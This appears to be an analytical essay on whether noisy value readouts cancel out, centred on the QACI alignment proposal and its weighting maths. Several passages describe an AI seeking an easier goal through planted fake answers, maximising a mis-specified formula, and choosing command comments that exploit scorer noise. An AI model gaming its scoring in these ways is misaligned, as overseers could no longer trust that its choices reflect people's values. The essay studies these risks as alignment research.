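# Recovering a value signal when most candidate readouts are meaningless

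## Value readouts and the argument that noise cancels

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on what people want. Most current methods choose one measure of what people want, such as a scoring model fit to human judgments, and train the system to score well on it. A few proposals would instead collect a huge number of candidate measures, assume that almost all of them are wrong, and average their results in the hope that the errors cancel and the few correct measures determine the outcome. The clearest case is QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), which Leake and Persson stated mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

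The hope that noise will cancel is older than alignment research. Firms that pay people online to label images or texts usually buy several labels for each item and take the majority. In *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Raykar and Yu (2012) studied the case where most of the labels come from people who answer at random.

### What counts as a value readout

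A value readout is any procedure that takes a source and returns scores for actions. The source can be a person, a trained network or a model of an entire world. The scores are supposed to reflect what someone values, but the procedure still counts as a readout if they don't. A readout is true if its scores track the values of the intended person, and meaningless if they have no connection to those values.

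The most familiar readout is a human rater, who scores two chatbot replies by saying which is better. Developers use these answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) places the answers on a spectrum from genuine preferences, which hold steady over time and across rewordings of the question, to "non-attitudes", which people give because someone asked, with no opinion behind them. Even sincere raters can be inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons.

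A reward model is a network that developers train on many such ratings so that it can score new replies without asking anyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on requests worded so that only one of four differently styled replies fit. The best result was 70% when the model had to choose between two replies (guessing would give 50%) and 49% when it had to rank the right reply above all three others (guessing would give 25%).

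The third case is a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to a network's activations, which are the internal numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, found that a simple probe on a small language model picked the reply a person had preferred in 61.5% of pairs. An earlier version of the paper reported 95.2% for a more elaborate classifier, but mostly because that classifier tended to score the first reply higher and the test always put the preferred reply first.

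A probe's accuracy also doesn't establish whose values it reads. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which tasks a model would choose. On one model, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with preferences it had not seen. By default the probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but when the researchers prompted the model to play an evil character, the order reversed. The probe was reading a real signal, but the signal reflected whichever character the model was playing, so it is no use for recovering a particular person's values.

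So real readouts are rarely wholly true or wholly meaningless. They can be compared on one scale by treating each one as a mix of the two. A probe that is right in 61.5% of pairs has the same average accuracy as one that copies the person's choice 23% of the time and picks at random the other 77%. The sharp division into true and meaningless fits QACI better than it fits raters, because most candidates in QACI fail to locate the person at all.

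### Averages, noise and drowning

To combine readouts, multiply each one's score for an action by the weight it receives, and add up:

S(a) = Σ wᵢ sᵢ(a)

Here sᵢ(a) is the score that readout i gives to action a, and the weights wᵢ are never negative and sum to one. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) uses the same formula for a crowd of human judges. The QACI texts call weight "mass". The true share, α, is the total weight of the true readouts.

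Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the person wants A. There are 100 readouts of equal weight, and each gives one point to either A or B. One readout is true and gives its point to A. Each of the other 99 gives its point according to an independent, fair coin flip.

The mean of a quantity is its average over many repetitions. A coin-flipper puts A ahead by one point half the time and behind by one point the other half, so its mean contribution to A's lead is zero. The variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, which is 1 here. Its square root is the standard deviation, a typical size for the error. Two readouts are independent if knowing one result doesn't help you guess the other. The variances of independent readouts add, so 99 coin-flippers together have a variance of 99 and a standard deviation of about 10 points. This is the random walk that Fowler's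 *The One-Dimensional Random Walk* introduces with a walker who steps forward on heads and back on tails. After 99 steps, the walker is typically about ten paces from the start. The signal-to-noise ratio is the lead that the true readouts supply divided by the standard deviation of everything else. In this pool it is 1 to 10, or 0.1.

A ratio of 0.1 is worth very little. If a coin settles ties, A wins 54% of the time.

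If the pool grows to 10,000 readouts, of which 20 are true, the true share drops from 1% to 0.2%. The signal is now 20 points and the noise from the 9,980 coin-flippers is about 100, so the ratio doubles to 0.2 and A wins 58% of the time. "Cancel" is a slightly misleading word because the total error still grows tenfold, though the number of readouts grows a hundredfold. If the true share had stayed at 1%, the ratio would have reached 1 and A would have won 84% of the time. At a fixed true share, the signal eventually outweighs the noise as the pool grows, which is why averaging over enormous numbers of candidates is attractive.

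The same ratio matters in ordinary AI training. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) applies it to GRPO, a training method that reinforces replies scoring above their group's average. When the judge's error is about as large as the true gap between a reply and that average, the measured gap can have the wrong sign, and training then pushes the model away from a reply that is better than average.

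A can win more often than not even if the true readouts usually don't affect the result. Suppose the one true readout in the pool of 100 had favoured B instead, with every coin landing as before. The winner would change in only 8 cases out of 100. In the pool of 10,000, reversing all twenty true readouts would change it in 16. In the remaining cases the true readouts have drowned, meaning they no longer affect which action wins. The term comes from *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which lists the signal ending up "completely drowned out" among the ways the scheme could fail. A may still win by luck after the true readouts have drowned, so one good result is weak evidence that they produced it.

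### The argument in four premises

The case for averaging over mostly meaningless readouts comes down to this:

1. Meaningless readouts favour no action on average.
2. Their errors are independent enough to cancel.
3. True readouts hold enough weight.
4. Choosing the top-scoring action does not exploit the noise that remains.

If all four hold, the true readouts favour the top action. The coin-flip pools satisfy the first two by construction and avoid problems with the fourth because they have only two actions. Real pools don't necessarily do either.

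Meaningless readouts can favour some options even on average. Raykar and Yu define a spammer as a rater whose chance of giving a label is the same whatever the truth is, so a spammer can still favour one label. Someone who approves 90% of items without looking at them is a spammer, and so is someone who approves everything. Kirin's flawed classifier gave the higher score to whichever reply came first in 76% of pairs, in both orders. Scoring each pair in both orders and averaging removed this bias, and accuracy settled at about 65%. This worked because swapping the replies exactly reversed the bias, but there is no obvious way to reverse a bias towards, say, confident-sounding plans.

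Human ratings also provide some evidence against the premise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency in two sets of ratings leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters' errors had cancelled out, removing them should have moved the averages much less. The result shows that the removed raters were adding more than random noise, though it does not prove that the remaining raters were right.

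Dependence between readouts is easy to overlook because it looks like strong agreement. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often ten AI judges made the same mistakes when comparing replies. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. At that level, the ten judges carried only as much evidence as 3.51 fully independent judges would. Varying the model family, prompt style or random seed of training did not eliminate the shared errors. These judges are far better than coin-flippers, so the figure does not transfer directly to a pool of meaningless readouts, but it does show that apparent variety is a poor guide to independence. Very unequal weights also prevent noise from cancelling. If one coin-flipper holds half the total weight, no number of small readouts sharing the other half can average out its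 noise.

The worked example varied the premise about weight. The true readouts add α times δ to the best action's lead, where α is their share of the total weight and δ is how much higher they score the best action than a rival. In the pool of 100, that is 0.01 times 1. An exact formula gives how large α has to be for a given δ and amount of noise. Because α measures weight, the number of true readouts doesn't matter by itself. In the pool of 10,000, twenty true readouts of ordinary weight raised A's chance of winning only to 58%, but a single true readout with a tenth of the total weight would have made A win practically every time if coin-flippers had shared the rest equally.

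The last premise is about choosing. Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and each is estimated with an independent error of standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because picking the maximum favors options whose errors happen to be high. This example comes from James Smith and Robert Winkler and is quoted in the reference entry *optimizer's curse*. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation figures, but it still showed that this expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. When only a tiny share of the readouts in a pool are true, the averaged scores of good and bad actions differ very little, so the expected disappointment is relatively large.

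*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the effect in AI systems that repeatedly adopt the best-measured change to themselves. The winner's measured gain overstates its true gain by (1 − h²) × σ × κ, plus any error common to all candidates. σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the fraction of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average value of the largest of a set of draws from a standard normal distribution, with one draw per candidate. With three equally good options, h² is zero and κ is 0.85, which reproduces Smith and Winkler's number.

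Overstatement alone would do no harm, since the winner could still be the best action. But the best action is less likely to win as the number of rivals grows. κ is about 3.2 for a thousand candidates and about 4.9 for a million. An action that the true readouts put two standard deviations ahead will usually beat a single rival but almost always lose to the highest-scoring of a million.

### Four kinds of meaningless readout

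Whether the premises hold depends on what the meaningless readouts are like, and the word covers four quite different things.

Some meaningless readouts are constant, meaning they give every action the same score. However many there are, they don't change the ranking, because they add the same amount to every action's total. If we replaced the 99 coin-flippers with 99 constant readouts, the single true readout would decide the ranking every time, still with 1% of the weight. A small weight is therefore not enough to drown out the true readout; the other readouts must also score some actions higher than others.

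Readouts that are independently random, like coin flips, each pull the aggregate in their own direction. It is realistic to hope that their effects will cancel if the share of true readouts is large enough for the size of the pool.

When readouts share a bias, averaging them does not remove it. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated two kinds of bad rater: spam workers, who each drew a random label for every task, and colluding workers, who all gave the same random label. A single colluder is indistinguishable from a single spammer. But if the 99 meaningless readouts in the pool of 100 all follow one coin, the result always matches that coin and the true readout has no effect, even if more copies are added.

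Some readouts mislead because a person or process built them to do so. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) separates spammers, who make no effort, from adversaries, who give wrong answers on purpose. It treats cooperating adversaries as a particularly hard case because many methods for combining labels assume independence. The simplest adversary reverses every label. As Raykar and Yu point out, such a rater carries as much information as an honest one, and becomes a good rater once someone detects the reversal and flips the labels back. Flipping can't fix a readout that steers towards an action its maker chose, because its scores are unrelated to the person's values. A few such readouts can change the result, because their combined effect grows in proportion to their number, as it does for true readouts, while the typical imbalance among coin-flippers grows only with the square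 root of theirs. Replacing 40 coin-flippers in the pool of 10,000 with 40 readouts that always favour B lowers A's chance of winning from 58% to 42%.

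## The QACI proposal: averaging over every way of locating a person's answer

Each readout in QACI is a guess about where one computer file sits in a mathematical model of all possible universes. If the guess is right, it leads to a real person and the answer that person would have given if asked how an AI should act. QACI's average also includes wrong guesses, as long as something at the guessed location passes for an answer.

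Tamsin Leake devised the proposal and founded Orthogonal, a European non-profit, to pursue this kind of research. Besides the formal post, Leake wrote a more accessible account as a dialogue between characters from the anime series Evangelion. In it, Leake separates the job of building an AI that is good at solving a mathematical problem from the job of choosing a problem whose solution would also be a good thing to do in the world. QACI attempts the second job.

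### From a random file to a scoring function

Before the AI starts, a computer generates a large random file and a person looks at it. Leake calls this file the question, and any such string of bits a blob. The file is noise, so there is nothing to answer. If it had contained readable text, the person would have spent about a week on a reply and saved it as a second file. QACI is about the reply the person would have written if the noise had been replaced with something like "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the length of the original file.

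The week in question is over before the AI starts, so the AI can't influence the person during it. Letting the AI question the person directly would be simpler, but it could give the AI a reason to manipulate the person into giving it an easy goal.

The mathematical goal has six steps:

1. Take a possible universe, given by a starting state and the rules that update it.
2. Find the random file somewhere in its history.
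3. Put the question text in the file's place and let the universe run on.
4. Find a signed answer in the resulting future.
5. Evaluate the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1.
6. Average the scores over all universes and all ways of finding the files.

The AI returns one action that it predicts will score highly, then halts. Leake suggests the action could be a Linux command, and expects it to build and launch a better AI.

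A week is a short time to decide what such a machine should do, so the person can get more time by answering with an expression that contains another question-answer interval, with notes for the next copy of themselves. That copy can do the same. The person can also give one problem to many copies at once, in case one of them has an accident during the week.

### Finding a file in the Game of Life

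Steps 2 and 4 are the hard ones, because a bare description of a universe doesn't label any of its particles as a hard drive. The dialogue builds toward a solution using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead and change by fixed rules. The state of this small universe at any moment is the list of coordinates of its living cells.

Suppose that some region of the grid stores a file, b. A program locates b if it takes the whole grid as input and outputs b. Many programs do this. One reads the right cells in the right order, while another doesn't use the grid and prints a copy of b from its own code. QACI counts them all but gives simpler programs more weight. If b is several gigabytes of random data, the program that prints a stored copy must be gigabytes long, while the program that reads the grid only needs instructions for locating b. So nearly all the weight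 goes to programs that find the file in the grid. Their total weight also measures how strongly the grid contains b.

Step 3 has to replace the file once it has been located, so Leake makes the program, now called f, output both the file b and a record τ (tau) of everything else in the grid. A second program, g, builds a new grid from τ and any other file b′ of the same length. The pair f and g passes if, for every possible b′, applying f to the new grid gives back b′ and the same τ.

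Leake concedes that this test may leave f and g too much freedom. For example, a pair could insert the new file correctly while scrambling the rest of the grid in a way that f can recognise and undo. The pair would pass the test, but nobody in the scrambled world could read the question. QACI relies on giving such pairs less weight rather than excluding them.

### What each location weighs

In the version for realistic physics, Leake and Persson weight a pair of programs roughly like this:

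weight = K(f, g) × δ(ω) × average of [ SimilarPasts(ω, ω′) ÷ (R(f) + R(g)) ]

Here ω is the state of the world that contains the original file, ω′ is the altered state that g builds, and the average runs over all possible replacement files.

K is the simplicity of the two programs together, so information they share counts only once. In the definition that Leake and Persson sketch, a description of ℓ bits that takes n steps to generate contributes 1/(2^ℓ × (n + 1))². Each extra bit divides a description's weight by four and doubles the number of possible descriptions, so the total weight of all descriptions of a given length halves with each extra bit. Most of the weight is therefore on the shortest programs that work, which limits how many readouts can cancel each other's errors.

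R is running time, in steps of computation. It affects a program's weight much less than length does, because weight is only inversely proportional to R. Taking ten times as long divides the weight by ten, which reduces it less than two extra bits of length would.

SimilarPasts measures how much history the altered world shares with the original. For each possible earlier state of the universe, it multiplies how strongly that state leads to ω by how strongly it leads to ω′, then sums the products. The scrambled world should score low, since hardly any ordinary past leads to it. A world in which only the file differs should score higher, especially if the file came from quantum randomness. In that case, according to the earlier post *QACI*, inserting a new question could amount to finding the branch of the universe where the random generator produced it.

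The remaining factor, δ(ω), depends mainly on time. For each pair of programs, QACI keeps only the world-states with the highest δ among those where the pair works, which are intended to be the nearest in time. QACI should then favor an answer saved within days of the question over a forgery from centuries later.

Two further files help identify the right universe. Leake and Persson propose filling them with identifying material such as the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. One file dates from before the question, and the other from after the question but before the AI's launch. The question and answer locations can also share a description of, say, how to read a particular laptop's memory, so that each only has to add a date and a memory range. Leake rules out drawing this shared description from the identifying files, because programs that already had the files' contents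 could print them without extracting them from the world.

A complete guess, h, consists of a universe, a shared description and a location for each of the three files. Its weight W(h) is the product of the weights of these parts. The score of an action is then

Score(a) = Σ W(h) × uₕ(a)

where uₕ(a) is the average score that a receives from the answers found under guess h. This is the sum S(a) of the previous section, except that the weights add up to less than one, which makes no difference to the ranking of actions. Leake and Persson call the averaging step Compose. They mark it as provisional, and suggest a bargaining rule called Rose as an alternative that would make threats between scoring functions less effective.

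Neither the formal post nor the dialogue estimates the true share, α, which here belongs to the answers the intended person would really have given.

### Where QACI relies on cancellation

From the start, Leake expected most readouts to be worthless. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the earliest version of the mathematics, predicts that an extraction program which works in one world will return "garbage" in nearly all others. Leake hoped that a program good at finding the question would find the answer often enough to "beat the overall noise of the failing cases".

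The post *QACI* then divides the failures into two kinds. In a naive mislocation, the programs pick out something irrelevant, and inserting a question produces garbled results. In an adversarial mislocation, an agent has filled its surroundings with fake questions and answers to capture as much of the weight as possible. The agent might be a distant alien civilisation, or the AI itself looking for an easier goal. Leake treats adversarial mislocation as the more serious danger, and the preference for answers close in time is one defence against it.

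The dialogue relies on averaging to handle naive mislocations, such as Leake's example of a "boltzmann blob", a copy of the file that turns up by pure chance somewhere in a vast universe. Scores are averaged by weight, and Leake argues that the signal from the correct locations will "hopefully" exceed the noise from these random ones. The dialogue gives no reason to think that the errors are independent, or that the correct locations have enough weight to overcome them.

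The word "naive" also lumps together constant readouts, independently random ones and ones that share a bias. Averaging won't remove a shared bias, even if nobody planted it. The rough sketch included a partial remedy for one possible source of shared bias, the arbitrary conventions for encoding programs. The person would choose between two actions instead of scoring them one at a time, and QACI would present each pair in both orders. A preference for the same action in both orders would count as real signal. But as with Kirin's classifier, the swap removes only biases that reverse when the order does. The formal version scores single actions and doesn't use the swap.

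### Design choices that change the noise

Several details of the formal version change how much noise gets into the average, and not always for the better.

Every scoring function must stay between 0 and 1. Without this limit, a single garbage function could return an astronomically large number and decide the outcome, however small its weight. The rough sketch clamped scores for the same reason. But functions with the same range can still differ in how much they influence the outcome. If a garbage function assigns each action a random score, spread evenly over the range, the typical gap between its scores for two actions, measured by the standard deviation, is about 0.41. If the person's function scores two good plans 0.80 and 0.81, the garbage function has about forty times as much influence on the choice between them at equal weight. The person could reduce the problem by using the whole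 range. Leake also suggests possible changes to the rule itself, such as giving extreme ratings less weight or giving each function a fixed number of votes to divide among the actions.

QACI evaluates each answer as an expression in a formal language, so "1+2" gives 3 and "hello" gives nothing. It discards any answer that doesn't produce a scoring function. Random text almost never produces one, so most meaningless answers are excluded instead of adding noise to the average. The meaningless answers that remain are a biased sample, because they must be well-formed mathematics, and short, simple expressions are likely to be overrepresented.

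Signatures filter out accidental matches. Without them, step 4 would favour the strings that are easiest to find, such as short messages or rows of zeros, which occur everywhere. So the answer file must begin with a cryptographic hash of the answer and question together, a fixed-length code that is practically impossible to guess without calculating it. Leake and Persson set its length at 2³¹ bits, about 270 megabytes. A random string has essentially no chance of starting with the right hash, and a reply to a different question won't match either.

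A location program might still compute the hash itself instead of locating it in the world. To prevent this, Leake and Persson require the hash to take longer to compute than a correct location program could run. This is not very reassuring, because the penalty for running time is mild. By the formulas above, making the hash a million times slower reduces such a program's weight only as much as ten extra bits of length would. According to the formal post, a later version might include a stricter check that no location program computes the hash.

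The recursive calls all reuse one question location. If each new interval in a chain had to find the question again, with a 90% chance of success each time, ten searches in a row would all succeed only 35% of the time. Leake instead passes the location already found as an input to the person's answer, so that every further call can use it. A chain that starts from the right file therefore keeps using that file, although each call still has to find its own answer.

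Normalisation probably has the largest effect. For each location of the question, QACI adds up the weights of all the valid answers found from it and rescales them to a total of one. Leake does this because the person may need to do something long and complicated, and a correct location shouldn't lose influence because its answer is hard to find. But the rule applies to wrong locations too. Suppose the correct location has a total answer weight of 0.001, and 1,000 equally easy-to-find wrong locations each have a total of one trillionth. Without normalisation, the correct location would hold more than 99.999% of the weight. With it, all 1,001 locations count equally, so the correct one holds about 0.1%.

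A wrong location drops out of the average only if it yields no valid answer. That may be uncommon, because the simplicity measure gives every program a nonzero weight, so a single extremely long program that happens to produce a signed answer is enough to keep the location in.

Normalisation also cancels much of the effect of the other filters. Signatures and the evaluation rule reduce the total answer weight at wrong locations, but normalisation scales whatever is left back up to one. Those filters still help at the correct location, where the person's answer competes with accidental ones. Normalisation would help if garbage answers were easier to find than the person's, because it would stop wrong locations from outweighing the correct one for that reason. Which effect is larger depends on how easy each kind of answer is to find, and nobody has measured that.

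### The objection that nobody can compute it

The sum includes infinitely many programs, all of which must always finish running, and there is no general method for identifying them. The result is "highly uncomputable", in the rough sketch's words, which raises the question of how an AI could pursue it.

Leake answers that people routinely make good guesses about quantities they could never compute. One character in the dialogue asks whether Shinji, another character, is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Computing the answer would require simulating the universe from its beginning up to Shinji, but anyone who knows him can answer in a second. An AI more capable than people should guess at least as well, and where it can't, it could ask someone.

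*The formal goal is a pointer*, a post from April 2024, generalises the reply. A goal only has to single out a person's values. It doesn't have to contain them or provide a practical way to calculate them, because a capable AI will work out the rest by some method that takes less computation. One commenter compared this to the phrase "the contents of the box I see in front of me", which refers to something definite even if the speaker doesn't know what is in the box.

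This answers the objection about computation well, but it doesn't show that QACI points at the right thing. If meaningless readouts outweigh the true ones, the formula still defines a best action, and an AI that approximates the formula well will pursue the wrong goal. The post acknowledges that an AI given a failed pointer would notice the failure and still maximise whatever the formula actually favours. The designers couldn't compute the average beforehand to check whether the true readouts had been outweighed.

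The limits of the AI might even help. Leake and Persson describe it as making a "high-expected-score guess". If it has no idea how some garbage program would score two actions, it expects the same score from that program for both, so the program doesn't influence its choice. Noise that the AI can't predict would then drop out, even where it would dominate the exact sum. However, this protection is weakest against short, fast programs, which carry the most weight and are also the easiest to run. It would shrink further as the AI, or the successor it builds, became able to compute more of the sum.

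Readers raised other doubts. One commenter on the dialogue thought the scheme wouldn't work at all unless the AI was strongly superintelligent, and preferred designs whose capability people could increase gradually. A commenter on the pointer post worried that an AI still too weak to understand its goal might make a catastrophic mistake. The same commenter asked what would happen if the chosen person's values were bad even after long reflection, giving Mao Zedong as an example. The post's author was 60% confident that nearly everyone, including Mao, would converge on much the same values if they were rational enough, but agreed that it would be a huge problem if they didn't. Even if the meaningless readouts cancelled out perfectly, the AI would still end up with the bad values of a badly chosen person.

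### Status since 2023

Most of the public work on QACI dates from the first half of 2023. On 5 May, Leake, who posts as carado, published *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, which calls QACI Orthogonal's "best candidate" for a formal goal. The formal post followed on 10 June. A survey of the field covering 2023, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, estimated that about three people were working on QACI full time, with at least $438,000 in funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

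There is little sign of progress on the mathematics after that. The 2024 pointer post defends the general approach but grants that QACI has "lots of problems", and it doesn't revise the formulas. Leake's profile, under the name carado, shows later posts on other subjects but no newer version of QACI. The work may still have continued, since the plan when Leake announced the organisation in *Orthogonal* was to be cautious about anything that might speed up AI capabilities, with unlisted posts as a reasonable default.

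The proposal also lacks experiments. The post *QACI* suggested that people could try out the search for files to some extent, and a toy universe like the Game of Life would be an obvious start, but the formal post and the dialogue contain only mathematics. In a later remark on the profile, Leake calls "malignancy in the prior" a crux for designing a goal of this kind, meaning that hostile agents inside some of the simplest programs could capture much of the weight. That remark concerns adversarial mislocations, and the claim that naive ones average out has not been developed further since the 2023 dialogue.

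## How much weight the true readouts need

Leake and Persson do not say how much weight the true readouts need for the noise to cancel, but a few lines of algebra give the answer in the most favourable case. Suppose that each meaningless readout scores each action independently and without bias towards any action, and that all the scores have the same standard deviation, σ. The true readouts still add αδ to the best action's lead, and their signal survives if αδ is large compared with the noise.

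### Comparing two actions

The noise depends on how evenly the weight is spread. Survey statisticians face the same problem when some respondents count for more than others, and their usual measure, which Leslie Kish introduced in 1965, is the effective number:

N_eff = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

For weights that sum to one, the effective number N_eff reduces to 1 ÷ Σw², the form given in *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021). As *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) explains, a weighted average has the same variance as a plain average of N_eff independent observations. A thousand equal weights have an effective number of 1,000. If one readout holds half the weight and a million others share the rest, the effective number is just under 4.

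Here the sums cover only the meaningless readouts whose scores vary, since constant ones add no noise. Each contributes its weight w times the difference between its scores for the two actions. A single score has variance σ², so the difference has variance 2σ² and the contribution has variance 2w²σ². Adding these up gives 2σ²Σw². The meaningless readouts hold nearly all the weight, so Σw² is very close to 1/N_eff, and the true readouts survive when

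αδ is well above √2 × σ ÷ √N_eff

The better action wins 84% of the time if the two sides are equal, and 98% if the left side is twice the right. We can check the formula against the coin-flip pools, where each coin-flipper's contribution to the lead had a standard deviation of 1. With 1 in place of √2 × σ, the formula reproduces the ratios of 0.1 and 0.2.

In an example closer to QACI, the true readouts hold a thousandth of the weight and favour the better action by 0.5, so its lead is 0.0005. Each meaningless readout draws its scores evenly from 0 to 1, so σ is about 0.29. With an effective number of one million, the noise is 0.00041, so the lead is 1.2 standard deviations and the better action wins 89% of the time. With an effective number of 100 million, the lead is 12 standard deviations and it practically always wins.

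A lead of two standard deviations would require about 2.7 million effective readouts. Halving either α or δ quadruples that number, because it varies with the inverse square of each. If a person scores two good plans 0.80 and 0.81, δ is 0.01 instead of 0.5, and choosing the higher-scored plan as reliably would require 2,500 times as many effective readouts, or nearly seven billion.

### An infinite pool that counts as seven readouts

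QACI averages over infinitely many programs, but this doesn't guarantee a large effective number. The law of large numbers, the theorem that averages settle down as observations accumulate, requires the largest single weight to shrink towards zero. Avena and da Costa (2020), in *Laws of large numbers for weighted sums of independent random variables*, point out that no such law can hold when the weights have a finite total, because the sum then converges to a random value. This applies to QACI, whose weights have a finite total by construction.

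A simplified version of its weighting shows how bad this can be. If every program of length L bits has weight 2^(−2L), the 2^L programs of that length have a combined weight of 2^(−L), and the total over all lengths from one bit upwards is 1. The squared weights at each length add up to 2^(−3L), which sums to 1/7 over all lengths, so the effective number is 7. (Counting an empty program of length zero lowers it to 3.5.) Although there are infinitely many longer programs, the two one-bit programs hold half the weight. With an effective number of 7 and the same σ and δ as before, the true readouts would need about 38% of the weight to give the better action a lead of two standard deviations.

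Very short programs can't find a file in a universe, of course. Suppose that only programs of at least L₀ bits can contribute, and that only a fraction p of those do. The same sums then give

N_eff ≈ 3.5 × p × 2^L₀

There are p × 2^L₀ contributing programs at the shortest length, and including all the longer ones multiplies the effective number by only 3.5. If the shortest workable program has 35 bits and one program in a thousand contributes, the effective number is about 120 million.

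The same rule also determines the true share, so that share can't be set separately, even though this case looks like the comfortable example above. In this pool, a single true program of 35 bits would hold about one part in 69 million of the weight, and its signal would be lost in the noise. A true program of 27 bits would hold almost a thousandth, because each bit removed multiplies its weight by four. The lead is 0.8 standard deviations if the true program is six bits shorter than its shortest meaningless competitor, and 13 if it is eight bits shorter.

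In this toy weighting, a few bits of program length decide the outcome. QACI's actual weights also depend on running time and on how well the altered world matches the original, and the normalisation step rescales them, so these figures don't apply to QACI. But adding longer programs has almost no effect there either. The simplest true readouts have to be either simpler than most of the meaningless ones or very numerous.

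### Choosing among many actions

A contest between two actions is also unrealistically easy. A Linux command of 125 characters takes up 1,000 bits, so an AI choosing a command of that length has 2^1000 candidates. Each candidate's average score carries its own noise, with a standard deviation of σ ÷ √N_eff. The best action has to beat the luckiest of its rivals, and the largest noise term among K actions is about

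σ × √(2 ln K) ÷ √N_eff

The square root is a poor approximation when there are few options. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* notes that for four options it gives 1.67 standard deviations, while the correct figure is 1.03. For 2^1000 options it gives about 37, with an error well under one percent.

That is enough to reverse the result in the example with the comfortable margin. With an effective number of 100 million, noise adds about 0.0011 to the luckiest rival, more than twice the 0.0005 that the true readouts add. The table uses the same α, δ and σ throughout.

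| Effective number | Better of two actions wins | Largest noise term among 2^1000 actions | Lead from true readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 55% | 0.11 | 0.0005 |
| 1 million | 89% | 0.011 | 0.0005 |
| 100 million | practically always | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| 10 billion | practically always | 0.00011 | 0.0005 |

The effective number needed grows only in proportion to the action's length, because each extra bit doubles the number of actions but adds a fixed amount to ln K. In this example, the lead matches the largest noise term when the effective number is about 470,000 per bit. That is 470 million for the 1,000-bit command and under four trillion for a one-megabyte program.

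The calculation also assumes that only one action is good. Suppose instead that the working part of the command takes 600 bits and the other 400 can hold any comment. There are then 2^400 commands that do the same good thing. With an effective number of 100 million, the highest-scoring of them gets about 23.5 standard deviations from noise and another 17 from the true readouts, which beats the 37 that the highest-scoring bad command gets from noise alone. In effect, the AI can choose a comment that raises the score on the meaningless readouts without changing what the command does. This only works if those readouts score different comments independently. A meaningless readout that ignores comments gives all 2^400 versions the same score, and choosing a comment doesn't help with one that depends only on the first few characters either.

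### The optimizer's curse

An action that wins partly by luck also has an inflated score, as Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In the corrected table from their simulation of three options, this inflation, which they call disappointment, was smaller when the best option won more often. When the true values were one standard deviation of the error apart, the best option won 73% of the time and the expected disappointment was 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, it won 98% of the time and the expected disappointment was 0.07.

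*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves a similar result for options whose scores accumulate step by step. The bias is largest when all the options are equally good.

In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the decision-maker starts with a view of how much the options are likely to differ, then shrinks each estimate towards the average, with noisier estimates shrinking more. This gives a realistic forecast of how good the chosen option will be. But if every action's score is equally noisy, every estimate shrinks by the same proportion and the same action still ranks first, so the remedy would not recover a signal hidden by noise.

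Shrinkage is more useful for deciding whether to act. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* derives a threshold for an AI system that is considering a change to itself. If the average proposed change does harm μ and the errors are independent, the system should accept a change only when its measured gain exceeds μ times the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the true effects. For example, if the average change does two points of harm, and the standard deviation is five points for the noise and one point for the true effects, the measured gain must exceed 50 points. QACI has no such threshold, so it picks the top-scoring action however small the margin.

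The same paper measured the curse in practice. Small language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept a new version if it scored best on a fixed set of test questions. The number of questions corresponds to the effective number. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 fresh questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Measured against the starting instruction, the overstatement averaged 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Under the square-root rule, it should halve each time the number of questions quadruples. It fell faster than that between 64 and 256 questions, but the loops reused their questions, so the rule is only a rough guide to them.

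However, better measurement did not reliably lead to better choices. Larger question sets improved real accuracy on sorting questions by type but not on grade-school maths. Most rewrites after the first were harmful, so there was often little improvement to find, even with a more accurate score.

### When the errors have heavy tails

So far the noise has followed a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of the sizes of financial losses, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) examines how heavy-tailed noise affects selection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

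In one model, the measured score U is the sum of the true value V and an independent error X. Optimising means keeping only the options whose U exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit. If X is heavy-tailed and V has sufficiently lighter tails, the average V of the surviving options falls back to the average of all options. If the tails of X fall off faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the surviving options grows without limit.

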